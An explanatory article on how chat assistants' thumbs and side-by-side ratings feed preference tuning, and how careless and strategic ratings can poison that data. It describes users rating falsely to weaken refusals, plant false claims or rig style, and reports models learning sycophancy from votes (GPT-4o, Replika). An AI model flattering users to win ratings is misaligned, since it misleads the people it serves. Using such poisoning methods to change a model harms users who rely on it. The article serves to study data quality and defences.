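# Careless and strategic user ratings as a source of poisoned training data in AI assistants

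## How ratings in a chat assistant become training data

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train these models in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to continue text from a very large collection, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate good answers to instructions. Next, preference tuning trains the model to give answers like those people have rated highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference tuning uses preference data, which are records of which answers people rated higher or lower.

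Much of this data comes from paid workers. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert writes that both paid workers and consumers provide data, and that professional workforces supply the datasets for the most popular models. Consumers usually haven't read any labelling instructions, and they didn't open the assistant to rate its answers. Some click anything to close the rating prompt. Others may rate falsely because they want to change or damage the model. How much harm either group can do depends first on how their ratings are used.

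### How assistants ask for ratings

The most familiar way to collect ratings is a pair of buttons under an answer. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) recorded in *Constraining Participation* that in May 2023 ChatGPT offered a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, either of which opened a text box with a few checkboxes. Google's Gemini labels its buttons "Good response" and "Bad response". Users can add a reason, such as "Offensive / Unsafe", which helps the company understand the rating, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. Because the reason is optional, many votes may arrive without one. Cooper and Zafiroglu, who also surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, concluded that such features encourage simple, frequent feedback about performance and discourage discussion among users.

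Other prompts ask users to compare answers. In 2023, when a ChatGPT user regenerated an answer, the interface asked whether the new one was better, worse or the same. Assistants also show two answers side by side and ask which the user prefers. Lambert reproduces a ChatGPT screen in which two test models gave answers with almost the same content, so even a careful reader has little basis for choosing. Arena, a public site that compares models through such votes, has offered a "tie" button.

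In a session survey, users rate a whole stretch of work instead of a single answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, shows the question "How is Claude doing this session?"

All these are explicit feedback, ratings that a user gives on purpose. Implicit feedback is what the company infers from a user's behaviour, such as keeping an edit or sending an annoyed follow-up. The code editor Cursor, for instance, trains on what its users do with its suggestions. Users don't have to answer carelessly to get rid of a rating prompt when feedback is implicit, which removes one motive for bad data, but they can still fake their behaviour.

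### From one thumbs-down to a changed model

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, gets a sensible answer and presses thumbs-down. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) write the resulting record as the prompt x, the answer y and the vote f, which is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire related conversation along with the vote. But the record doesn't include a reason for the vote unless the user typed one.

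The company then has to turn many such records into a reward, a number that training can push upwards. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, set out the standard procedure, which starts from pairs of answers and the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The formula P = σ(r(A) − r(B)) gives the probability P that a rater prefers answer A to answer B for the same prompt, where r(A) and r(B) are the answers' rewards. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z into a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is about 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, about 0.95. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference. The formula can also be used to estimate that difference from votes. If three in four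 raters prefer A, the estimated difference is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

The company can't look up the true rewards, so it uses ratings to train a reward model that predicts how good people will find an answer. Training minimizes a loss, which for each pair of answers is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows as the chosen answer's score falls below the other's.

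In the next step, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. The program maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β · KL. The KL divergence measures how far the assistant's answers have drifted from those of a frozen earlier copy, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly drift is penalised. Without the penalty, maximising reward could make the answers worse in other ways, such as less grammatical.

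The boiled-egg vote does not fit this procedure well, because the user saw one answer and the formula needs two. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that drops the separate reward model, also needs pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) for single votes. They took the idea from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In the form that Hilel and colleagues use for thumbs votes, the loss for one record is:

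loss = 1 − σ(f · β · (d(x, y) − z₀))

d(x, y) = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the frozen copy. So d is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. The reference point z₀ is the average of d over the answers that the model in training would give to this prompt, which is again the KL divergence. The vote f is +1 or −1, as before. The developer chooses β, which here sets how quickly the loss levels off as the model moves away from the copy. Training minimises the average loss over all records.

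At the start the two models are identical, so d and z₀ are both zero and the loss is 1/2 whatever the vote. If β = 1 and z₀ stays near zero, halving the probability of the egg answer lowers d to about −0.69. Multiplying by the vote, f = −1, makes this positive, and the loss drops to 1/3. Doubling the probability would instead raise the loss to 2/3. Training therefore lowers the probability of the sensible answer, just as it would for a bad one. One record among many thousands changes the model very little, but the effects of records that push the model in the same direction add up.

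The full objective, as given in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), also includes a weight λ_D on the terms for desirable answers and a weight λ_U on the terms for undesirable ones. A developer can use these weights to make up for a shortage of one kind of vote. This would also magnify errors, since tripling the weight of thumbs-downs triples the weight of false ones too.

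Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, and could match it with up to 90% fewer examples of good answers. Single votes are therefore enough to tune a model. But their comparison with DPO split existing preference pairs into separately labelled answers, so it is weak evidence about votes from hurried users of a product.

Less is public about how deployed assistants are trained, but user ratings have certainly been used to train them. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI trained reward models for GPT-4 on feedback about false answers, collected through ChatGPT's interface, together with other labelled comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew within days, had an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down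 data. The post gives no formula for that signal, which may have come from a reward model or from something closer to KTO.

### Training, tests and product metrics

A rating changes a model's parameters only if the company trains on it. Companies also use ratings for other purposes, and the buttons look the same to the user in each case. Lambert notes that side-by-side choices may train future models or only measure how current ones compare, depending on the application.

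One of these uses is the A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares its results with the existing version's. OpenAI runs such tests before a release and looks at thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and implicit feedback from usage patterns. Ratings in an A/B test cannot put a new fact or habit into a model, because the model is already finished, but they can still help a worse model win the test. OpenAI launched the April 2025 update based on "positive signals from the users who tried out the model", although some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

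The other use of ratings is as a product metric that tracks user satisfaction over time. A false rating here misleads the company about its customers but doesn't change the model. Claude Code's session survey is an example. Anthropic's *Data usage*, part of the Claude Code documentation, calls the survey a "simple product satisfaction metric" and contrasts it with thumbs feedback and with reports sent through the `/feedback` command. When a user responds to the survey, including by clicking "Dismiss", Claude Code records only the rating and none of the conversation.

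A second prompt may follow, asking whether Anthropic can look at the session transcript to help improve Claude Code. If the user agrees, the program uploads the transcript, including source code, and Anthropic keeps it for up to six months. According to the same documentation, the company cannot use the survey responses or these transcripts to train its models. If Anthropic follows its documentation, a programmer who presses a random number to dismiss the question makes the satisfaction score less accurate but does not affect any training data. Answering the survey also does not change the user's general training setting, so if a consumer has allowed training on their sessions, Anthropic may still train on the session itself, without the survey rating.

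### What the providers' terms allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let consumers keep their chats out of model training, but all three make an exception for chats that the user rates with a thumbs up or down.

ChatGPT users can opt out of training, but if they later give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI can still train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, effective 8 October 2025, are firmer, stating that the company "will" train on material users give feedback on, even if they have opted out. Anthropic's help article on the same subject says only that it "may" do so.

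According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying answers, updated on 26 October 2026, users can keep future chats out of model improvement by switching off the "Keep activity" setting, unless they submit feedback. If they do, Google collects the feedback and all their chats from the last 24 hours, not just the rated conversation, including any uploaded files and connected-app data in them. It uses this material to improve its services and "machine-learning technologies".

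If users have opted out of training, a company can generally train only on the conversations they chose to rate. This exception affects data quality as well as privacy, because a user who presses thumbs-down in irritation may give the company both a long private conversation and a poor label.

The companies differ in how long they keep this material. Anthropic stores rated conversations for up to five years, a period it extended to feedback in the autumn of 2025, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. It removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback and does not combine the feedback with the person's other conversations. Google uses trained teams to review feedback and keeps the reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. OpenAI's article gives no retention period. Removing the link to an account protects the rater but makes it harder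 to notice that one person has submitted hundreds of odd ratings. To check for this, a company would have to look before removing the link or keep an anonymous label for each rater.

Business customers get stricter defaults. OpenAI does not train on their data unless they opt in. In the Playground, its test page for developers who use its API, the thumbs-down button appears only after the account owner has enabled feedback sharing, according to OpenAI's guidance for business customers. Anthropic does not normally train on commercial customers' data either, but clicking a thumbs button is again an exception, according to *Is my data used for training*. One employee's rating can therefore make a conversation available for training while colleagues' unrated chats remain excluded. Google notes that different terms may apply to work and school accounts.

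These permissions allow each of the three companies to use thumbs votes in training, but they don't specify how many votes are used.

### Careless, strategic and sincere votes

Three people might press thumbs-down on the same answer about boiling an egg for different reasons. The first hasn't read the answer and wants to dismiss the rating box. This is a careless rating, which is given without judging the answer, often to close the prompt. The second sells electric egg cookers and wants the assistant to stop recommending saucepans. This is a strategic rating, which misstates the user's view in order to change what a model or a ranking does. The third prefers a softer egg. This is sincere disagreement, in which honest ratings differ because the question has no single best answer.

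Only the egg-cooker seller is poisoning data in the strict sense, which means deliberately placing data in a training set to change the trained model's behaviour. The careless user may do similar damage without meaning to. The lover of soft eggs has made no mistake, and a company that deleted such votes as noise would train its assistant to serve the majority taste. All three leave the same record, with the same x, the same y and f = −1. An optional reason or comment helps a little to tell them apart, but the careless user will skip it and the seller can lie in it.

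Adding up the votes does not separate the cases either. Suppose 100 people choose between answers A and B, with 80 votes for A and 20 for B. All 100 votes could be honest. Or all 100 people might prefer A if they read both answers, but 40 click at random and half of those clicks land on B. Or all 100 might prefer A, but 20 vote for B as part of a campaign. The Bradley-Terry model fits the same lead for A in every case, the logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. That number is a fair summary of opinion if the voters are honest, but it understates how much better people find A if some of them click at random or vote as part of the campaign.

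A longer record of each person's votes might distinguish careless raters from strategic ones. Random clicks should disagree with other people's ratings equally on every subject, while a strategic rater's unusual votes should cluster around whatever that rater wants to change. A sincere minority taste is harder to distinguish from strategic rating because it can also be consistent and confined to one subject.

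## Ratings given to make a prompt disappear

Suppose OpenAI asks a ChatGPT user to choose the better of two 500-word answers. Reading both takes four minutes at about 250 words a minute, while clicking on one takes a second. Reading carefully may get the user a slightly better answer for the task at hand. But one vote changes a future model very little, and most of the benefit goes to OpenAI and other users. A user who wants to get back to work therefore has good reason to click either answer without reading them.

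### What users complain about

Users have complained about these comparisons on OpenAI's community forum, and a few describe what they do instead of choosing. Young, in *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, writes that the narrow panes on an iPad cut off the edges of both answers, so users have to keep scrolling sideways to read them. When short of time, Young skips the choice or will "pick one randomly". In *I like the way you had it before*, a user who relies on ChatGPT for work misses an older layout in which clicking 1 dismissed the choice immediately. Clicking 1 every time would produce a long run of votes for the first answer. Shortcuts can also record votes that nobody meant to give. Anthropic had to fix a fault in Claude Code that recorded a single-digit reply as a session rating if the user typed it just after the assistant had finished.

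The user who posted *Stupid Feature* felt forced to pick between two answers that differed only in one capital letter, and on other occasions between two wrong answers. In *Incorrect use of UI/UX when choosing "Which response do you prefer?"*, another user wanted to copy part of an answer but could only select one answer as the better one. A user in *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* objects to unpaid testing and deletes the whole chat when the question appears, which at least adds no false vote to the data.

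These posts show why people click carelessly, but not how many do. People who complain on a forum are probably more annoyed than the average user. Some posts also date from the time of GPT-4o, so the prompts may have changed since.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about how they correct AI assistants. One usually repeated the request "out of sheer laziness". Another looked only at an answer's overall structure, which they called a "gut check". Several found it hard to explain why an answer was wrong. The same paper cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained written feedback. Most people, then, don't comment on an answer unless asked, so pressing people to vote also collects votes from those who would otherwise have stayed silent.

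### Satisficing

Survey researchers have studied this behaviour for decades. Krosnick (1991), in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, proposed that when a question takes a lot of thought, some people satisfice, meaning they give an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. In the milder form, they think about the question only partly and may take the first option that seems reasonable. In the stronger form, they don't think about it at all and may answer at random or give everything the same score.

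Both forms of satisficing can occur when an assistant shows two answers. A mild satisficer reads the left-hand answer, finds it good enough and selects it without reading the other. A strong satisficer selects one without reading either. The mild satisficer's vote still contains some information, because the user found the left-hand answer acceptable. But the company stores the vote as a win for the left-hand answer over the right-hand one, even though the user never compared them.

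More recent studies use the term careless responding. *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (2023) favours a definition that includes unintentional carelessness. It also notes that careless answers aren't always random, since some people fill in a repeating pattern such as 1-2-3-4-5. It mainly studies people who begin a questionnaire carefully and become careless partway through. Someone who uses an assistant all day may change in the same way. If so, it would be a mistake to classify users permanently as careful or careless.

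*Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load* (2026) argues that researchers have been too quick to blame low motivation and have paid too little attention to people's spare mental capacity. Young's complaint fits this view. Young wants to help OpenAI and has sent it detailed feedback before, but picks at random when reading the answers takes too long.

### Fast answers, the same score, the same side

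Careless answers are often very fast. *Meeting effectiveness and inclusiveness* (Hosseinkashi et al., 2023) studied a survey that appeared at the end of video meetings and asked for two star ratings. Much like users asked to rate an AI assistant, people had finished one thing and wanted to get on with the next. Although they could cancel the survey or wait 30 seconds for it to disappear, 82% of the ratings for the meeting's effectiveness were five stars. Keeping only surveys that had taken more than four seconds lowered the share with five stars on both questions by 14 percentage points.

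Very fast answers were more often perfect scores, although a person who has just left an excellent meeting can also press five stars quickly. Hurry doesn't explain all the high scores, since people whose next meeting began within five minutes gave lower ratings.

Another sign is that a person gives the same score every time. *Submitting surveys via a conversational interface* (2020) measured satisficing by how much each person's answers varied. For an assistant, this is weak evidence on its own, since a user who always presses thumbs-up may be happy with the answers. The scale also affects how much scores vary. In an email experiment, Hosseinkashi et al. replaced the stars with phrases running from "Not Effective" to "Very Effective", and the answers became much more varied. Some people may give five stars because they have learned from shops and taxi apps that five stars is the normal score.

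The last sign that users are rating only to dismiss a prompt is that they always choose the same side. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) built a coding assistant that showed programmers two suggested completions in random order. Pressing Tab accepted the top one and Shift-Tab the bottom one, and a programmer who wanted neither could keep typing. Careful judges should therefore have chosen the top completion about half the time, but users chose it 86% of the time.

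The top completion received 86% of the votes. If some users always pressed Tab to accept it and the rest judged fairly, splitting their votes evenly, the Tab-pressers would have had to cast 72% of all votes. But users took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top completion and 9 seconds to accept the bottom one, so Chi and colleagues concluded that choosing the top one was not automatic. Both findings are consistent with mild satisficing, in which programmers read the top completion and accept it if it is good enough. Satisficing would also fit the finding that people who chose the bottom completion took longer when the two were similar, as they would if they were comparing them, while people who chose the top one did not.

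An earlier analysis by Arena found that the top completion's quality hardly affected the vote. Users accepted 86.7% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's completions and 85% of Gemini Flash's when they appeared on top, compared with 23.4% and 12.8% when they appeared at the bottom. Perhaps both models were usually good enough to accept, and only the users who looked further noticed which was better. Random ordering kept either model from getting an unfair advantage, but many of the votes were weak evidence of which completion was better.

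### What votes were worth in BlenderBot 3

The best public measurement of the quality of users' ratings comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed about 227,000 conversations from the chatbot's first three and a half months. Users could rate any message thumbs-up or thumbs-down and give a reason for a thumbs-down. About 31% of users rated at least one message. The researchers then had three crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, judge each sampled message as good or bad, and used the majority judgment.

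| What the user did | Share of messages that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|
| Liked the message | 89.7% |
| Gave no rating | 82.5% |
| Disliked it, reason "other" | 70.5% |
| Disliked it as nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Disliked it as inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Disliked it as off topic | 38.4% |

A thumbs-up was weak evidence that a message was good, because most unrated messages were good too. A thumbs-down was stronger evidence that a message was bad, but still unreliable. If the four reasons are weighted by how often users gave them, crowdworkers would have judged about 49% of the disliked messages good.

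Carelessness alone is an implausible explanation for these disagreements. Suppose that careful users always agreed with the crowdworkers and careless users pressed buttons without looking. Careful users would then never flag a good message, while about 82.5% of careless flags would land on good messages, the same share as among unrated messages. For 53.2% of the "nonsensical" messages to be good, about 64% of those flags would have to be careless. That share is implausibly high because users could continue the conversation without rating a message, so few had a reason to press a button without looking.

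Sincere disagreement probably accounts for much of the gap. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreements to the difficulty of judging conversation, and think much of the feedback was genuine even in conversations with many offensive messages. Users also know what they meant by a question, so a user may find a reply nonsensical when a crowdworker who read the question differently finds it sensible. The crowdworkers could also have been wrong or careless.

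The researchers also trained reward models on both kinds of rating. The model trained on users' votes predicted the crowdworkers' verdicts with 80.7% accuracy, while the one trained on crowdworkers' labels reached 88.8%, although there were about four times as many user votes. This comparison favours the crowdworkers because their verdicts were also the test, so a user who disagreed with them for a good reason still counted as wrong.

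BlenderBot 3's figures may also understate carelessness in other products. Its thumbs were optional, so the figures don't cover prompts that interrupt someone's work. No company or research group appears to have published a figure in 2025 or 2026 for the share of an AI assistant's ratings that are careless. Copilot Arena comes closest, but it measured a preference for one position rather than carelessness itself.

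Newer research shows how often an honest complaint reflects a personal wish. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected critical remarks that users had written in real chats. They asked a language model whether each remark should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it answered yes for 47.9%. A human checked 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86.1%. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A thumbs-down from this user would have looked like a mistake to a crowdworker who thought the first recipe was good. Written remarks take more effort than a click, so the percentage may be different for thumbs votes.

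### Changing the prompt

Making the answers easier to read would reduce the work of rating them without discouraging anyone from voting. Young asks for wider panes or answers that expand to the full screen. Other remedies would leave the company with less data.

A visible skip button removes the main reason for a careless click, but some people who would have voted honestly will also press it. When rating is optional, most answers get no rating. BlenderBot 3's users, for example, rated fewer than one in twenty of its messages. The people who still vote may not be typical. In their ChatGPT survey, Cooper and Zafiroglu found that frequent users, especially daily ones, were more likely to give thumbs feedback. The remaining votes may therefore be more careful but overrepresent the tastes of heavy users. *Disable "How is Claude doing this session" feedback prompts in Claude Code* describes a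 setting that goes further than a skip button by turning off the session survey permanently. In *AI Assistant*, a customer of the software company JetBrains asked for a "Don't show again" button on a similar prompt.

A "both bad" or "no difference" button would have let a user with two wrong or identical answers say so. The company can't put this vote directly into the Bradley-Terry loss, which requires a winner. It can discard the pair, use a formula that allows ties, or treat "both bad" as two thumbs-downs, which KTO can learn from. But survey researchers count "don't know" as a common satisficing answer, meaning one given to save effort, and hurried users may press the new button for the same reason. "No difference" is the safer button to offer them, because a careless press loses the company one comparison, while a careless "both bad" counted as two thumbs-downs may train the model away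 from two good answers.

Prompting users less often may also improve the ratings they give. Hosseinkashi et al. tried showing their survey after 1%, 5% or 15% of meetings, and also after 15% with at least seven days between surveys for the same person. The seven-day gap produced the lowest share of perfect scores. The researchers took this as a sign of more honest answers, although nobody knew how many meetings had really been perfect. With a gap like this, an assistant would get at most about 52 votes a year from each user, so the company would take longer to notice a user who always picks the left-hand answer.

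Asking for a reason after the vote can make ratings less accurate. In the original meeting survey, anyone who gave less than five stars saw a second page asking how the meeting could have been better. Hosseinkashi et al. removed this page for some of about 8,000 users in a six-week experiment, and the share of perfect scores fell. They had expected a shorter survey to give better data because it took less effort. Users may also have learned that five stars ended the survey sooner. An assistant that demands a reason only after a thumbs-down could teach its users to press thumbs-up. Demanding a reason after every vote would treat both buttons equally, but more people would give up on rating.

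Making the reason optional avoids most of this problem, and BlenderBot 3's results suggest that optional reasons are useful. Crowdworkers disagreed with users much less often about messages marked "off topic" than about those marked "other", so a company could give more weight to the "off topic" votes. For users who struggle to explain what is wrong, Sharma and colleagues built a version of the chat interface with six feedback aids. In a test with 20 people, participants gave more frequent and better feedback with it than with ordinary ChatGPT. But they were volunteers doing set tasks, and people trying to finish their own work may ignore the aids as they ignore the rating buttons.

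## Ratings given to steer the model

Some users give false ratings to change the model. They might do it for amusement, to make the assistant more obedient, or to gain an advantage over a competitor. Only the AI companies see the ratings, so outsiders can't count these users. The best-known attack on a chatbot did not use ratings.

### Trolls

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a young American woman. Within hours it was posting racist messages. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Neowin reported that users could tell Tay to repeat what they had said, and some made it repeat hateful remarks. Microsoft took Tay offline and apologised.

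Tay's attackers manipulated it through conversation, so they saw the result at once and could share it. Someone who gives false ratings has to wait until the company trains a new model, and may never learn whether the ratings had any effect. False ratings are therefore poorly suited to trolls who want a quick laugh.

Hostile users of BlenderBot 3 could both insult the chatbot and rate its replies. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages as offensive. This put 60,128 of the 227,637 conversations, or 26%, in the adversarial group, and they describe about 30% of participants as behaving this way. They call the split "relatively arbitrary". One flagged message is enough in any conversation of fewer than 20 messages, so the group includes people who swore once as well as people who spent an hour trying to make the chatbot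 say something vile.

Most of these users don't seem to have rated falsely. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers judged 80.9% of liked messages to be good, compared with 76.6% of unrated ones. If users had been rewarding bad behaviour, the liked messages should have been worse. The gap was wider in ordinary conversations, at 91.7% against 84.8%, so a like from a hostile user was weaker evidence that a message was good, but still evidence on average. Users in adversarial conversations also rated less often, 3.1% of the chatbot's messages against 5.0%, and supplied about a fifth of all ratings. These averages could still hide a few determined trolls, but the 30% figure is not an estimate of how many ratings were false.

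### Users who want a different model

A user who is tired of refusals could press thumbs-down on every refusal, including the ones they privately think are right, to get a later model that refuses less. The company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, tunes its model on users' votes and has described a related problem. When users upvote replies that agree with them, the model may learn to agree too readily, even with people who mean to manipulate or abuse it. This is a side effect of ordinary votes, and the company reported no campaign to weaken the model's safeguards.

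Users who wanted GPT-4o back probably had the strongest reason to organise. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it within days, after protests under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. OpenAI permanently removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

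The known protest was public and mostly verbal. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. About 11% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about collective action, which Wu defines as petitions, community action and efforts to gain publicity. The definition does not mention ratings. One petition had almost 21,000 signatures, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026). In a related protest against ChatGPT's automatic switching between models, campaigners urged users to complain to consumer agencies, review the app and cancel their subscriptions.

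No public evidence confirms that users organised a campaign of false ratings over GPT-4o. They could have arranged one in private groups, which a study of public posts would miss, and only OpenAI could check its records for a sudden rise in thumbs-downs.

Ratings would also have been an indirect way to save GPT-4o. Thumbs-downs on GPT-5's answers can't bring GPT-4o back, although they might make GPT-5 look unpopular or push its successor towards the older style. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that the company would watch how many people used GPT-4o when deciding when to retire it. A user loyal to GPT-4o therefore had more reason to open extra chats with it than to rate GPT-5 falsely. Opening chats just to raise the usage count would be a strategic use of implicit feedback.

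### Protesters, rivals and propagandists

Other protesters may want to punish the company and not care which model it offers. In late February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of War. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store rose by 775% in a day, and that the app received more than 5,000 of them on 2 March. Lee's figures don't show whether anyone organised this. The reviews rated the app rather than individual answers, so they weren't preference data, and a one-star review can be an honest verdict on a company. If the same people had pressed thumbs-down on answers they thought were good, those votes would have been strategic ratings and could have reached training.

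A commercial rival could gain customers by making a competing assistant worse, or could try to make it recommend the rival's products. But the rival would have to submit many false ratings without knowing how the assistant's developer uses them, and being caught could be expensive. Rigging a public leaderboard benefits the rival sooner, because its own model rises in the ranking.

A propagandist might use ratings to make an assistant repeat a false claim to people who trust it, and planting facts this way has worked in experiments. There is no widely known, confirmed case of a rival or a propagandist doing this through a deployed assistant's rating buttons. Both would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of a known case is weaker evidence that they haven't done it than it is for protesters, who usually want attention.

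### Why exaggeration can pay

People can also rate strategically without wishing anyone harm. Suppose five users want warmth levels of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6, and the company sets its assistant to the mean, 3.6. If the last user reports 10 instead of 6, the mean rises to 4.4, and the assistant is 1.6 away from what that user wants instead of 2.4. The three users who want 2 or 3 each end up 0.8 further from what they want, and the one who wants 4 is as far away as before.

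The others can exaggerate too. On a scale from 0 to 10, the users who want 2, 3 and 3 would report 0, and those who want 4 and 6 would report 10. The mean is then 4, and nobody can do better by changing their own report. The assistant is only a little warmer than honest reports would have made it. But in the company's data, users now appear split between two extremes, when most of them wanted something moderate.

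The median is much harder to move. The median of the five honest reports is 3, and it stays at 3 whatever the last user reports.

Users of AI assistants mostly choose between answers instead of giving numerical scores, but they can exaggerate this way too. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that standard RLHF in effect combines preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer a point each time a voter ranks it above another answer.

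Suppose five users compare a plain, a warm and a rambling style of answer. Three prefer plain to warm and warm to rambling. The other two prefer warm to plain and plain to rambling. If all five vote honestly on every pair, plain gets 8 votes, warm 7 and rambling none. If the two who like warm answers best falsely vote for rambling over plain, plain drops to 6 votes, rambling gets 2, and warm wins with 7. Both still voted honestly in every comparison that included a warm answer, so a company that checked only the votes for warm answers would find nothing wrong.

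### A formal model of strategic raters

Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse this kind of behaviour with a model in which k users each rate n pairs of answers. The company chooses the pairs in advance. Each answer has d features, such as warmth or length, and each user gives every feature a weight. The answer's reward for user i is the weighted sum:

r_i(A) = θ_i · φ(A)

Here φ(A) lists the answer's features as numbers, and θ_i lists the user's weights. Users vote according to the Bradley-Terry model, but a strategic user votes as if their weights were different. The company wants to maximise users' average reward from the trained model, while each user cares only about their own reward. A training method is strategyproof if no user can expect to gain by voting according to false weights, whatever the others do.

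One example has two users and two possible answers. Suppose the features are warmth and detail. User 1 cares only about warmth, with weights (1, 0), and user 2 cares only about detail, with weights (0, 1). Answer A has features (0.5, 0.5) and answer B has (0.75, 0). User 1 pretends to dislike detail by voting as if their weights were (1, −1).

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| User 1's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
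| User 2's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both vote honestly | 1 | 0.75 |
| User 1's pretended reward | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if user 1 pretends | 0.5 | 0.75 |

With honest votes, the company trains the model to give answer A. With user 1's false votes, it trains the model to give B, so user 1's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and user 2's falls from 0.5 to 0. User 1 doesn't have to vote very differently to achieve this. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, user 1 would choose B over A about 56% of the time when voting honestly and about 68% of the time when pretending.

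A company might try to prevent this by training the model for the least satisfied user instead of the average user. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that MaxMin-RLHF, a method built on that idea, can be manipulated in the same way. If user 1 pretends that answer A is worth nothing to them, they appear to be the least satisfied user.

In an extreme case, one strategic user among many can also do great damage. Suppose ten users care mildly about accuracy, and an eleventh cares only about getting a certain sign-off. The answers with this sign-off are inaccurate and full of capital letters, and nobody cares about the capitals. If the eleventh user votes as if they strongly preferred capital letters, that preference can outweigh the ten mild ones. The model then gives answers that include the sign-off but are almost worthless to everybody. The attack works on a method that estimates the strength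 of each user's preferences separately and then averages them. If a company pools all votes in one reward model, strength of preference counts for less, but users can still manipulate the votes, as the rambling-answer example shows.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof method, which removes every incentive to lie, achieves in the worst case no more than 1/k of the best possible average reward with k users, even with unlimited ratings. Their proof turns an election into a preference-tuning problem by treating each candidate as an answer. It then applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting. Under this theorem, if a voting rule allows three or more different winners and never rewards a false vote, one voter must decide every result.

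Suppose there are 100 users and the deciding user likes answer A slightly more than B. The other 99 love B and get nothing from A. The model will give answer A, for a total reward of 1, when B would have given almost 100. Choosing the deciding user at random doesn't improve the worst case. The theorem rules out a training method that is always both strategyproof and close to the best for users. Most groups of users disagree far less than in this example, so the theorem doesn't mean that a strategyproof assistant would normally be a hundred times worse.

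### The median method and its price

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the impossibility result by restricting the problem. They assume that the company can adjust each feature of the model independently, like separate dials, so that making answers warmer never forces them to be longer. Their algorithm, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that best explains a user's votes.)

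1. Estimate each user's weights from that user's ratings alone, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the users' weights.
3. Score each possible model using the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow.
4. Choose the model with the highest score.

If the algorithm had everyone's exact weights, it would set warmth to its maximum when the median weight for warmth was positive and to its minimum when the median was negative. A user who likes warmth already counts on the positive side, so claiming to love it would change nothing. Claiming to dislike it could change the result, but only by lowering warmth, so no user could do better than by being honest.

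In practice, the algorithm must estimate the weights from votes, and errors in those estimates leave users a small incentive to lie. The most a user can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the user's number of ratings, so someone with 400 ratings can gain at most about half as much as someone with 100. The limit also depends on how varied the rated answers are, because a user can exploit preferences that the ratings barely test.

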